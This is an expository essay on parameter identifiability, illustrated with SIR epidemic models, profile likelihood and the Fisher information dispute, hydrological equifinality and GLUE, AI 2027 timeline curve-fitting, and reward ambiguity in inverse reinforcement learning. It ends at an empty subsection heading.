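# Model identifiability: when data cannot pin down parameters, from statistics to reward learning

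## When data determine a parameter, in principle and in practice

A parametric model describes data by a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of a finite list of numbers called parameters. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) states this condition as a one-to-one map from the parameter to the distribution of the data. Two parameter values that give the same distribution are observationally equivalent. Any data set is equally probable under both, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

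Economists were working on the problem by the 1940s. Each year's price and quantity mark the point where the supply and demand curves cross, and these points alone don't determine the slope of either curve. If a rise in incomes shifts demand but not supply, the points move along the supply curve and reveal its slope, but the slope of the demand curve remains undetermined.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data from the given measurements would determine it. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it to useful precision. A parameter that is not structurally identifiable is not practically identifiable either, but a structurally identifiable parameter may still have no usable estimate. A model can also be identifiable locally, among nearby parameter values, but not globally. Preston and colleagues illustrate this with the curve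 exp(−θ1·t) + exp(−θ2·t). Swapping θ1 and θ2 does not change the curve, so perfect data determine the two rates but not which is θ1 and which is θ2.

### Two epidemics with the same reports

The SIR model of an infectious disease sorts a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people. Its first two equations are

S' = −bSI

I' = bSI − gI

where the prime denotes change per day, b is the transmission rate and g the recovery rate. Suppose a health authority finds a constant fraction k of the people infected at any time, so that reported cases are y = kI. The authority knows neither k nor the starting numbers S0 and I0, which makes five unknowns with b and g.

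Now multiply S and I by a constant L, and divide b and k by L. New infections per day become (b/L)(LS)(LI) = L·bSI, which is just what populations L times larger require, so both equations still hold. The reports become (k/L)(LI) = kI, the same as before. With L = 5 and g = 0.25 per day (an average infection of four days), the result is a pair of epidemics like these:

| | Small epidemic | Large epidemic |
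|---|---|---|
| Susceptible at the start, S0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Infected at the start, I0 | 10 | 50 |
| Fraction reported, k | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Transmission rate, b | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| R0 = bS0/g | 2 | 2 |
| Reported cases at the peak | 772 | 772 |
| People infected in all | about 8,000 | about 40,000 |

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak. R0 is 2 in both columns and the daily reports are identical throughout the outbreak, but the number of people who fall ill differs fivefold. Even perfectly accurate daily counts would not distinguish the two cases.

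A short calculation shows what the reports do determine. Write u for y'/y, the relative growth rate of the reports. Because y is proportional to I, u equals bS − g. Differentiating once more and substituting I = y/k gives

−u'/y = (b/k)·u + (b/k)·g

A noise-free curve gives both u and −u'/y at every moment. Plotting −u'/y against u gives a straight line with slope b/k and intercept (b/k)·g, and dividing the intercept by the slope gives g. The first report gives kI0, and the initial growth rate plus g gives bS0. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) lists these four quantities, g, b/k, bS0 and kI0, as the determinable ones for this model. R0 can also be determined, since it is bS0 divided by g, but k, b, S0 and I0 cannot be determined separately. The survey *Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (2020) reaches an equivalent list and remarks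 that the original SIR model had received surprisingly little such study for such a commonly used model.

Knowing the population size removes the ambiguity here if nobody is immune at the start, because S0 + I0 is then the whole population and a census count of 10,010 rules out the large epidemic. But *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* adds an unknown fraction of people who start out immune, and finds many combinations of transmission rate, reporting fraction and prior immunity that give the same growth rate and the same reported final size. The ambiguity does not depend on assuming that k is constant. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026) replaces kI with an unknown function of I, and when the population size is unknown, the dynamics and the function can still be recovered only up to a scaling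 factor.

Whether parameters are identifiable can depend on what is measured. If the authority counted every new infection, its data would be bSI, which the rescaling multiplies by L, so the two epidemics above would no longer produce the same data. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) analyzes that case with a computer algebra program, which classifies both b and g as globally identifiable. Such checks are now routine. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025) timed a program called StrucID on sixteen models, some with more than twenty parameters, and each took less than two seconds. They consider the structural problem effectively solved for models built from ordinary differential equations, but the practical one still open.

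### What early reports leave open

Suppose now that k and the population size are known, so that the scaling problem is gone. In the first days of an outbreak hardly anyone has yet been infected, S stays close to S0, and the reports grow as

y ≈ kI0·exp((bS0 − g)·t)

The early growth rate depends only on the difference bS0 − g. With bS0 = 0.5 and g = 0.25, the growth rate is 0.25 per day and R0 is 2. With bS0 = 0.75 and g = 0.5, the growth rate is the same, but R0 is 1.5. Starting from S0 = 10,000, I0 = 10 and k = 0.5, the model gives about 59 reported cases on day 10 for the first pair and about 56 for the second, a difference well within ordinary counting noise. The curves diverge once susceptible people begin to run short, and reports peak at 772 for the first pair and 320 for the second.

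In the early phase u barely changes, so all the points on the straight line above fall in nearly the same place, and with noise they cannot determine both a slope and an intercept. The failure is practical rather than structural, because the curves differ slightly even on day 10 and exact data would still determine both.

*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* follows this process through a whole epidemic. At first, the plausible parameter values quickly narrow to those that give bS0 − g the right value. As infections level off, the height and timing of the peak narrow them further. The recovery rate becomes clear only gradually during the decline, and b, g and S0 take especially long to learn. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 wave in England* describes the same difficulty in practice. The early growth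 rate is easy to estimate from population counts, but converting it to R0 also requires the typical time between one infection and the next, which generally has to be estimated from data on individuals, often from households.

### The profile likelihood

Modellers usually use the profile likelihood to find out which of these situations they are in. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data under that value. The procedure for the recovery rate g is as follows.

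1. Adjust all the parameters together until the log-likelihood is as high as possible, and note this maximum.
2. Fix g at another value, refit all the other parameters, and note the best log-likelihood attainable.
3. Repeat for a range of values on both sides of the estimate.
4. Plot twice the shortfall from the maximum against g. The values where the plot lies below 3.84 form the 95% confidence interval.

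In large samples, twice the shortfall approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when the fixed value is the true one, and 3.84 is the 95% point of that distribution. Refitting the other parameters is essential, because someone who changed only k in the epidemic model would see the fit get much worse and wrongly conclude that the reports determine k.

When b, S0 and I0 are refitted at each value of k, the profile of k is flat, because some values of these parameters always restore the original fit. A flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability, and how the other parameters change along it shows which combinations stay fixed (here kS0, kI0 and b/k). A one-sided profile has a definite minimum and crosses the threshold in one direction, but levels off below the threshold in the other. The data then give a lower bound but no upper bound, or the reverse,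 and the parameter is practically non-identifiable.

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues introduced this diagnostic in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (2009), using a real data set. Their model describes the JAK-STAT pathway, in which the hormone erythropoietin acts on a receptor at the cell surface and a protein, STAT, carries the signal into the nucleus. The experimenters had measured activated STAT and total STAT in the cytoplasm, both in arbitrary units. Four of the model's seven free parameters had flat profiles: one reaction rate, the starting concentration of STAT, and the two factors that convert concentrations into measured units. Along the profile, the starting concentration multiplied by any one of the other three stayed constant. This is the same scaling problem as in the epidemic example, because the data do not fix an absolute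 concentration.

A fifth parameter, the rate at which STAT enters the nucleus, had a best estimate of about 0.32 and a lower bound of about 0.07, but no upper bound. Along its profile, the predicted measurements stayed within their error bars, while the levels of two forms of activated STAT that the experiment had not distinguished moved in opposite directions. Raue and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the ratio of those two forms and one absolute concentration. They repeated the analysis with invented values for both measurements. All four flat profiles acquired a minimum, although the new data covered only one of the four parameters directly. The nuclear entry rate also gained an upper bound. One of the four, the reaction rate, was still practically non-identifiable.

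Whether a parameter counts as identifiable depends on where the threshold is set. Raue and colleagues used the stricter of two thresholds, which covers all seven parameters jointly. In *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, Wang and Hao (2026) fitted the same pathway and classed the rate of entry into the nucleus as identifiable. A different threshold may partly explain this result. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the confidence level is arbitrary, but defend the definition as the only one that gives a clear criterion and accounts for the actual data.

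### The dispute over the Fisher information matrix

Computing a profile is slow because each point requires a new fit. A faster method examines the fit only near the best estimate. Let V be the matrix whose entries give the change in each predicted data point per unit change in each parameter. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the Fisher information matrix is F = VᵀV/σ². It describes how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from the estimate. If moving the parameters in some direction changes no prediction, F has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. The rescaling of S0, I0, b and k is one such direction. With early data, raising g and bS0 together barely changes the predictions, so the corresponding eigenvalue is small but not zero.

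When predictions depend linearly on the parameters, as Preston and colleagues explain, the inverse of F gives the exact uncertainty of the estimates. For nonlinear models it is an approximation that improves as data accumulate. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call F misleading for practical identifiability, which they define as a finite confidence interval for every parameter. They show that the interval computed from F can be too wide, too narrow, or finite even though the profile has no bound on one side. The last problem occurs in the JAK-STAT model, where the curvature at the best fit implied an upper limit of about 1.4 for the rate of entry into the nucleus, although the profile has no upper bound.

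By contrast, Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, prove that practical identifiability is equivalent to F being invertible. They use a different definition, under which parameters are practically identifiable if a small change in the data moves the estimate by at most some constant multiple of that change, however large the constant.

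A function that Preston and colleagues use, f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ, illustrates the difference. If a single measurement of f, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives 1.05, the best estimate of θ is 20. F is small but positive, hence invertible, and a tiny disturbance of the measurement moves the estimate by about 400 times its own size. By the 2025 definition, θ is identifiable. Yet as θ goes to infinity, the prediction tends to 1, only half a standard deviation from the measurement, so twice the log-likelihood shortfall never exceeds 0.25 for θ above 20. The profile interval therefore begins near 4 and has no upper end, while the Fisher interval runs from about −58 to 98 and is wrong at both ends. Lowering the measurement by 0.05, half the standard deviation of the noise, would send the estimate to infinity.

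So the theorem and the criticism are compatible, because Wang and Hao's definition concerns arbitrarily small disturbances, while Wieland and colleagues' concerns disturbances the size of the actual noise. The definitions differ less in applications, where Wang and Hao treat eigenvalues below a cut-off, such as 0.0001 or 0.000001, as zero. They choose the cut-off to suit each application, which is at least as arbitrary as choosing a confidence level.

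The definitions do not settle whether the local approximation gives the right uncertainty, and on that question the later evidence favours the critics. The 2025 proof assumes that the model fits the data closely. In the 2026 paper, Wang and Hao report that the equivalence does not carry over unchanged when sizeable misfits remain, and they add the curvature terms that F leaves out. For one HIV patient, Fisher intervals were 25 to 31 times wider than those from a full sampling of the plausible parameter values, while the corrected intervals agreed with the sampling to within about 3%. The corrected method is still local, and for one combination of JAK-STAT parameters it returned a finite but poor stability where the profile had no upper bound. Testing whether F is invertible is therefore a quick first check, but a profile is a better basis for an interval that someone intends to use. *Parameter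 uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) similarly treats the two as complementary and notes that local measures often rest on linear approximations or rule-of-thumb thresholds.

### Four remedies

The simplest response is to estimate only the identifiable combinations. Writing X for bS turns the epidemic model into X' = −(b/k)·X·y and y' = (X − g)·y, which has four unknowns (g, b/k and the starting values of X and y) instead of five. This version forecasts future reports as well as the original and yields R0, but it cannot determine how many people are infected. Wieland and colleagues describe this loss of scale as the usual drawback, and note that finding combinations with a biological meaning is still hard in larger models.

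When the data cannot determine the quantity of interest, the remedy is to measure something else. Testing a random sample of the population would estimate I directly and so determine k. *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission* (2022) reports that identifiability improves considerably in several epidemic models when data on both new and current infections are available. Better data of the same kind can also resolve practical non-identifiability, if they are collected at informative times. A few reports from around the peak help more than thirty more from the exponential phase. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) formulates the choice of data as a search for the experiment that makes the 95% profile interval as narrow as possible.

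Outside knowledge can substitute for missing data. If clinical studies put g at 0.25 per day, an early growth rate of 0.25 implies that bS0 is 0.5 and R0 is 2. But approximate knowledge may not be enough. *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola* starts from fairly tight ranges, 8 to 12 days for the latent period and 5 to 9 for the infectious period, with about 70% of cases fatal, and still finds no one-to-one relation between the early growth rate and R0. An assumption can also be mistaken for a finding. Wang and Hao's 2025 framework adds a penalty that holds the undetermined directions near a chosen value, after which every parameter counts as identifiable, although that certainty comes from the penalty rather than the data. Wieland and colleagues likewise object that Bayesian priors with no basis in real biological information mask the problem.

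The last option is to report the whole set of values that fit. This practice is familiar in hydrology, where Keith Beven calls the abundance of acceptable models equifinality. Wieland and colleagues describe a version of the profile likelihood for predictions, which fixes the predicted quantity, refits every parameter under that constraint, and keeps the predictions that fit well enough. In the epidemic example, this gives a narrow range for future reports and a wide one for total infections. Which predictions are precise depends on how the model is used. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters unimportant to the fit can become critical when someone applies the model under new conditions. Suppose the authority vaccinates 5,000 susceptible people at the start. The small and large epidemics are observationally equivalent until that day, but the vaccinations lower the reproduction number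 from 2 to 1 in the small one, which stops growing, and only to 1.8 in the large one, which continues.

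## Models with more parameters than the data can support

The vaccination example has close counterparts in hydrology, where a model fitted to past river flow may have to forecast the flow after loggers clear a forest or the climate warms. Precipitation may evaporate from leaves, lie for months as snow, pass through plants or sink to the groundwater. A modeller who omits any of these processes knows that the model is wrong, so modellers add an equation for each one. Most of these equations have coefficients that nobody has measured at the scale of a whole valley. HBV, a widely used Swedish model, passes precipitation through five stores (snowpack, meltwater, soil moisture, and an upper and a lower zone). The version that Janssen and Yang (2026) use in *Beware of complexity bias* has 15 parameters. Models of soil chemistry and of the land surface in climate simulations grow in the same way.

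Modellers usually set these coefficients using rainfall, temperature and the flow at a single gauge. The gauge records the combined effect of everything that happens upstream, and many combinations of coefficients can produce the same flow. A model with more free parameters than the data can determine is overparameterized. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, points out that testing hypotheses makes the problem worse, because a modeller has to add parameters to represent the process being tested, often without new data to set them.

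### How many stores a river record supports

Jakeman and Hornberger (1993), in *How Much Complexity Is Warranted in a Rainfall-Runoff Model?*, asked how many parameters a record of rainfall and streamflow can support. They studied seven catchments (areas of land that drain to a single point): two each in Australia, Scotland and North Carolina, and a 490-square-metre experimental plot at Hydrohill in China. The largest covered about 90 square kilometres. They used one year of daily rainfall and streamflow for each catchment except Hydrohill, where they used a single storm of about 34 hours with readings every six minutes.

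Their model first converts rainfall into "excess" rainfall, the part that reaches the stream, by multiplying each day's rain by an index of how wet the catchment already is. It then routes the excess through linear stores. A linear store releases a fixed fraction of its contents per day, so its outflow dies away exponentially after rain. Jakeman and Hornberger tried one, two and three stores, in series (one emptying into the next) or in parallel (each emptying into the stream), and computed two numbers for each arrangement. The fit, D, is 1 minus the variance of the model's errors divided by the variance of the flow. The average relative parameter error divides the variance of each estimate by the square of the estimate and averages the results. These are the figures for the Kirkton stream in Scotland:

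| Arrangement of stores | Parameters in the linear part | D | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 2 | 0.728 | 0.175% |
| Two in series | 3 | 0.728 | 292.149% |
| Two in parallel | 4 | 0.733 | 0.278% |
| Three in series | 4 | 0.740 | 4.549% |
| One in series, two in parallel | 5 | 0.742 | 836.647% |
| Three in parallel | 6 | 0.746 | 19,528.081% |

Going from two parallel stores to three improves the fit slightly, raising D by 0.013, but leaves the parameters almost undetermined. The parameter error grows by a factor of about 70,000, from 0.278% to 19,528%. If every parameter were equally uncertain, these errors would mean a standard error of about 5% of the estimate with two stores and 14 times the estimate with three.

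The error measure is crude because dividing by the squared estimate inflates the error of any parameter whose estimate is close to zero. This may be why two stores in series look worse than three. But the same pattern appears at other sites. At Monachyle, the neighbouring stream, a third parallel store raises D from 0.685 to 0.695 and the error from about 1.6% to 90%. At one of the Australian sites, D falls slightly, from 0.787 to 0.785, while the error rises from about 0.1% to 366%. The errors for three parallel stores are smaller at the North Carolina streams, at about 7% and 50%. Jakeman and Hornberger saw no substantial gain in fit beyond two parallel stores at any of the six sites. They interpret the two stores as quick flow and slow flow. The record supports about half a dozen parameters, including those for converting rainfall.

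The Hydrohill data show how real processes can become undetectable at the outlet. Troughs there collected water separately at the surface and at three depths, and the four flows, analyzed one by one, contain five distinct components. When Jakeman and Hornberger added the flows together, as a stream gauge would measure them, two components were enough to reproduce 89% of the variance. This failure is practical rather than structural, because in experiments with synthetic data they could identify more than two components when the streamflow had no noise. With noise, they could identify three only when the noise was impractically low.

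Jakeman and Hornberger cite earlier studies with similar findings. In 1985, Hornberger and others used a model with 13 parameters for processes they had observed in the field. They found that rainfall and flow data could not reliably determine the 13 values, and that about four parameters seemed to be enough. In 1988, Hooper and others found that even a very simple six-parameter model was overparameterized. Maps of soil and terrain do not help much, because a modeller would still need flow measurements at about every second store. Jakeman and Hornberger still advise against abandoning physically based models, because they consider the insights from these models extremely useful to science even when the parameters cannot be estimated rigorously. Their result applies to rainfall, temperature and streamflow data from temperate climates, and they expected richer data, such as radar maps of rainfall,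 to support more detail.

### Equifinality and the dispute over GLUE

Jakeman and Hornberger's results favour a smaller model. Beven prefers to keep the larger models and stop searching for the best parameter set, because the set that appears to fit best may change with new data or a different measure of fit. His equifinality thesis holds that many representations of a system are acceptable, that they cannot easily be rejected on the evidence, and that a forecast's stated uncertainty should reflect them all. He took the word from systems theory and from the study of landforms, where similar hills can result from different histories. The thesis is broader than non-identifiability, because the acceptable models need not fit equally well, may differ in structure, and may all be wrong.

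In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley turned the idea into a procedure, Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE).

1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter and draw many parameter sets at random.
2. Run the model with each set and score its fit to the record.
3. Discard every set whose score falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Weight the predictions of the remaining sets by their scores, and report the resulting range.

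The score need not be a probability, so a modeller may simply use D. Statisticians object to this freedom. Mantovan and Todini (2006), in *Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment*, called the method incoherent, meaning that it does not learn from data as Bayesian statistics requires.

For example, suppose one parameter set achieves a D of 0.80 on a year of daily flows and another achieves 0.79, so their error variances are in the ratio 20 to 21. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the likelihood is proportional to the error variance raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of days. One year of data then favours the better set by 1.05 to the power 182.5, or about 7,400 to 1. GLUE with D as the score weights the two sets 0.80 to 0.79, and would do the same after ten years if the scores stayed the same. Multiplying the weights from each of the ten years would instead give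 about 1.13 to 1, so the result depends on how the modeller divides the record, which it would not in a Bayesian calculation.

Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, replied that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE that requires very strong assumptions about the errors. The factor of 7,400 is correct only if each day's error is independent evidence, but a rain gauge that misses a storm, or a simulated water store that drains too slowly, produces errors that last for days or weeks. Beven and colleagues made minor changes to Mantovan and Todini's hypothetical example and found that the formal method gave well-defined but incorrect parameter distributions.

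The criticism is sound when the error model is right, because GLUE then discards information and overstates the uncertainty. The error model is rarely right for real rivers, and the reply is stronger there. But the reply does not justify any particular score or threshold, and the width of a GLUE forecast depends on both. The cut-off for a profile likelihood has a known error rate when its assumptions hold. Beven and colleagues concede that it is difficult to choose between methods on reasoned grounds, because hydrologists do not understand well enough how much information their data contain. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) continued the argument in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al*, where they elaborated on their critique of GLUE.

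### Prediction without explanation

Parameter sets that forecast next week's river flow about equally well can imply different processes inside the catchment and different responses to a change. Suppose two models both estimate that 500 mm of water evaporates from a region each year. In one, 400 mm passes through plants (transpiration) and the rest evaporates from soil and wet leaves. In the other, transpiration is 200 mm. Records of the total cannot distinguish them. If clearing the land halves transpiration and changes nothing else, the total drops to 300 mm in the first model and 400 mm in the second.

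Disagreements of this size occur in current models. In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) studied a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles, in which neural networks supply the coefficients of physical equations. They trained ten copies on the same observations, which include total evaporation but not its components. When the copies differed only in their random starting values, transpiration's share of total evaporation had a spread of just 0.031, so the data could appear to determine it well. They then added a training term that pushed each copy's transpiration away from its nearest neighbours', and restricted that term to adjustments that, to a first approximation, did not affect the fit. The spread rose to 0.491. Every copy trained this way still had a lower test error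 than the worst ordinary copy, and the median error was also slightly lower.

Agreement among separately trained networks is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the quantity they agree on. Gikalo and colleagues tested one model and one internal quantity, and they regard the spread they found as a lower bound.

The neural networks that predict streamflow directly are not meant to explain it. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), one of the best performers, carries information about past weather forward from day to day. Its weights cannot have a unique physical meaning, because swapping two of its memory units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged, just as swapping the two rates leaves a sum of two exponentials unchanged. Yet it predicts better than models whose parameters have physical names. Janssen and Yang fitted HBV to 401 catchments in the United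 States and compared it with published LSTM results. HBV did better on the data used to fit it than the LSTM did on unseen data, but HBV's performance dropped sharply on unseen events.

A drop that large is surprising for a model with 15 parameters and thousands of observations. Janssen and Yang propose that part of the cause is "complexity bias", the fitting procedure's tendency to choose parameter values that keep more of the model active. For example, HBV has a coefficient for fast surface flow that matters only when stored water exceeds a threshold, which is itself a parameter. If the threshold is higher than any level in the record, the coefficient has no effect and the model effectively has 14 parameters. Values that activate optional parts give the model more freedom to fit noise. Janssen and Yang also cite a 2016 study by Fowler and others, who traced around 40% of models' failures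 in unseen climates to choosing the wrong parameter set during fitting.

Extra measurements have not reliably improved predictions, since they can constrain the parameters of a flawed model without correcting the flaw. Janssen and Yang list studies that fitted models to snow cover or soil moisture as well as streamflow, and in all of them predictions of unseen streamflow stayed about the same or got worse. Another study greatly reduced equifinality by fitting several features of the flow at once, but this did not improve predictions under new conditions.

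Hybrid river models are meant to combine a neural network's accuracy with interpretable physics. *Parameter estimation for land-surface models using Neural Physics* (2025) describes one in which an LSTM predicts the 15 parameters of the Xin'anjiang rainfall-runoff model. The paper lists sensitivity to training data and physically inconsistent predictions among the unsolved problems of such hybrids. *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover* (2026) calls reducing equifinality a key challenge and cites a hybrid whose network infers only one sensitive parameter, under added constraints. That design is consistent with Jakeman and Hornberger's advice to estimate no more parameters than the data support.

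### Six forecasts from eleven data points

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend face the same difficulty with far less data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 80% success. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic set the horizon required for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland set it at 10 years.

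They gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this date is the same whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond.

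titotal then fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The difference in fit was negligible, but a refitted version of the superexponential curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while a curve with gradually accelerating growth gave a few months. titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a story to justify it, and dated the two thresholds on each:

| Assumption | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
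|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, Jurkovic's median values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating growth | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them, and some fit only if one accepts a reason for ignoring certain data points. Unlike the two epidemics with identical reports, these curves separate as time passes, so more data of the same kind will eventually distinguish them. But people who have to plan before then cannot wait for those data.

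The forecasters replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many lines fit the data and paid titotal $500 for finding errors, one of which had moved the median arrival date by about nine months. Under Lifland's settings, correcting all the errors that titotal and another critic had found moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters maintained that a flawed model together with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone.

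They also kept the superexponential shape, for conceptual reasons rather than because of the recent data. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if finite computing power and research can produce such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This argument uses outside knowledge in place of missing data, and it leaves the timing open. They conceded that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite, although they thought this less likely.

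Later evidence counts against the extremes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. In August 2026 the group still forecast the full automation of coding for a later date, so the two fastest curves were too fast. The plateau also looks doubtful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. But titotal chose the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily, and a higher one remains possible.

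The shape of the curve is still in dispute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that disagreement about it can lead to vastly different predictions, so they turned to other data, namely how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue it earns. The forecasts have meanwhile moved in both directions. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, went further, forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

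The main reason for the November change was a METR estimate that the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If that is right, the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the original scenario. But the estimate has its own identification problem. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives METR's central figure as 1.9, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

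The relationship between benchmark horizons and real work is also unclear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. More benchmark results could narrow the choice among titotal's curves, but only measurements of real work can show how to convert a benchmark horizon into the date when an AI can do a researcher's job.

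## Inferring rewards when the agent's decision rule is assumed

A model's unknown parameters can also be an agent's goals. Someone who wants to know how a driver weighs time against tolls may have only a record of the driver's routes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers an agent's reward function from observed behaviour. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

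The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state and chooses an action, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward from every state.

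A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since every policy earns zero. If we assume only that the agent acts optimally, this reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose an agent in state s0 has two actions. L gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. R gives a reward of 0 and leads to state s1, where the only action is an exit with a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, R is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an optimal agent always takes it. An observer who knew the rewards for L and R would learn from this choice only that the exit's reward is more than 1.11. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that this difficulty is general in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Except when there is a single state and two actions, some reward functions have all the same optimal actions but rank the other policies differently.

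Noisy behaviour contains more information. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with probability

exp(β·Q(s,a)) / sum of exp(β·Q(s,b)) over all actions b

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The number β, known as the temperature parameter, sets how consistently the agent picks the better action. With β = 1, the agent takes R 69% of the time, and if the exit paid 3 it would do so 85% of the time. The frequencies therefore show how much better R is, but only relative to the noise. Doubling every reward and halving β changes nothing, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, fix the noise level and measure rewards in units of it.

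Even when β is known, a policy doesn't provide enough values to determine the rewards. If each reward depends only on the state and the action, |S| states and |A| actions give |S||A| unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) free values, one fewer per state than the number of rewards. In the example, where s1 has a single action, there are three unknown rewards and one free probability, two fewer than needed.

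An operation called potential shaping accounts for them. Choose any function F that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for each step by

R' = R + γ·F(next state) − F(state)

Along a path s0, s1, s2, ..., the first step adds γF(s1) − F(s0) to the discounted return, and the second adds γ²F(s2) − γF(s1). The γF(s1) terms cancel, as do the matching terms at each later step, so only −F(s0) remains. The return of every path from a state s therefore falls by F(s), and so does the value of every action in s. This puts an extra factor of exp(−βF(s)) in both the numerator and the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so the action probabilities stay the same.

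In the example, let F(s1) = 5 and let F be 0 elsewhere. The reward for R becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for the exit becomes 2 − 5 = −3. The total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8, as before. The two rewards are observationally equivalent, even though the original describes an agent that goes to s1 only to collect 2 at the exit, and the new one describes an agent that is rewarded for going to s1 and penalized for leaving.

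Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state as well, which adds a second kind of ambiguity, redistribution. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state has the same average as 4 for A and −2 for B, and only the average affects behaviour. They prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

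Neither ambiguity is harmful in the environment where the observer learned the reward, because neither changes the ranking of policies. To measure errors, Skalse and Abate remove shaping and redistribution from the true and the inferred reward, rescale both to the same length and take half the distance between them. This error is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when the rankings are opposite. It bounds the worst-case regret (the value lost under the true reward by following the inferred one) from above and below, up to constant factors. The error is zero when behaviour is Boltzmann-rational and the model is correct.

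### Using a reward in a new environment

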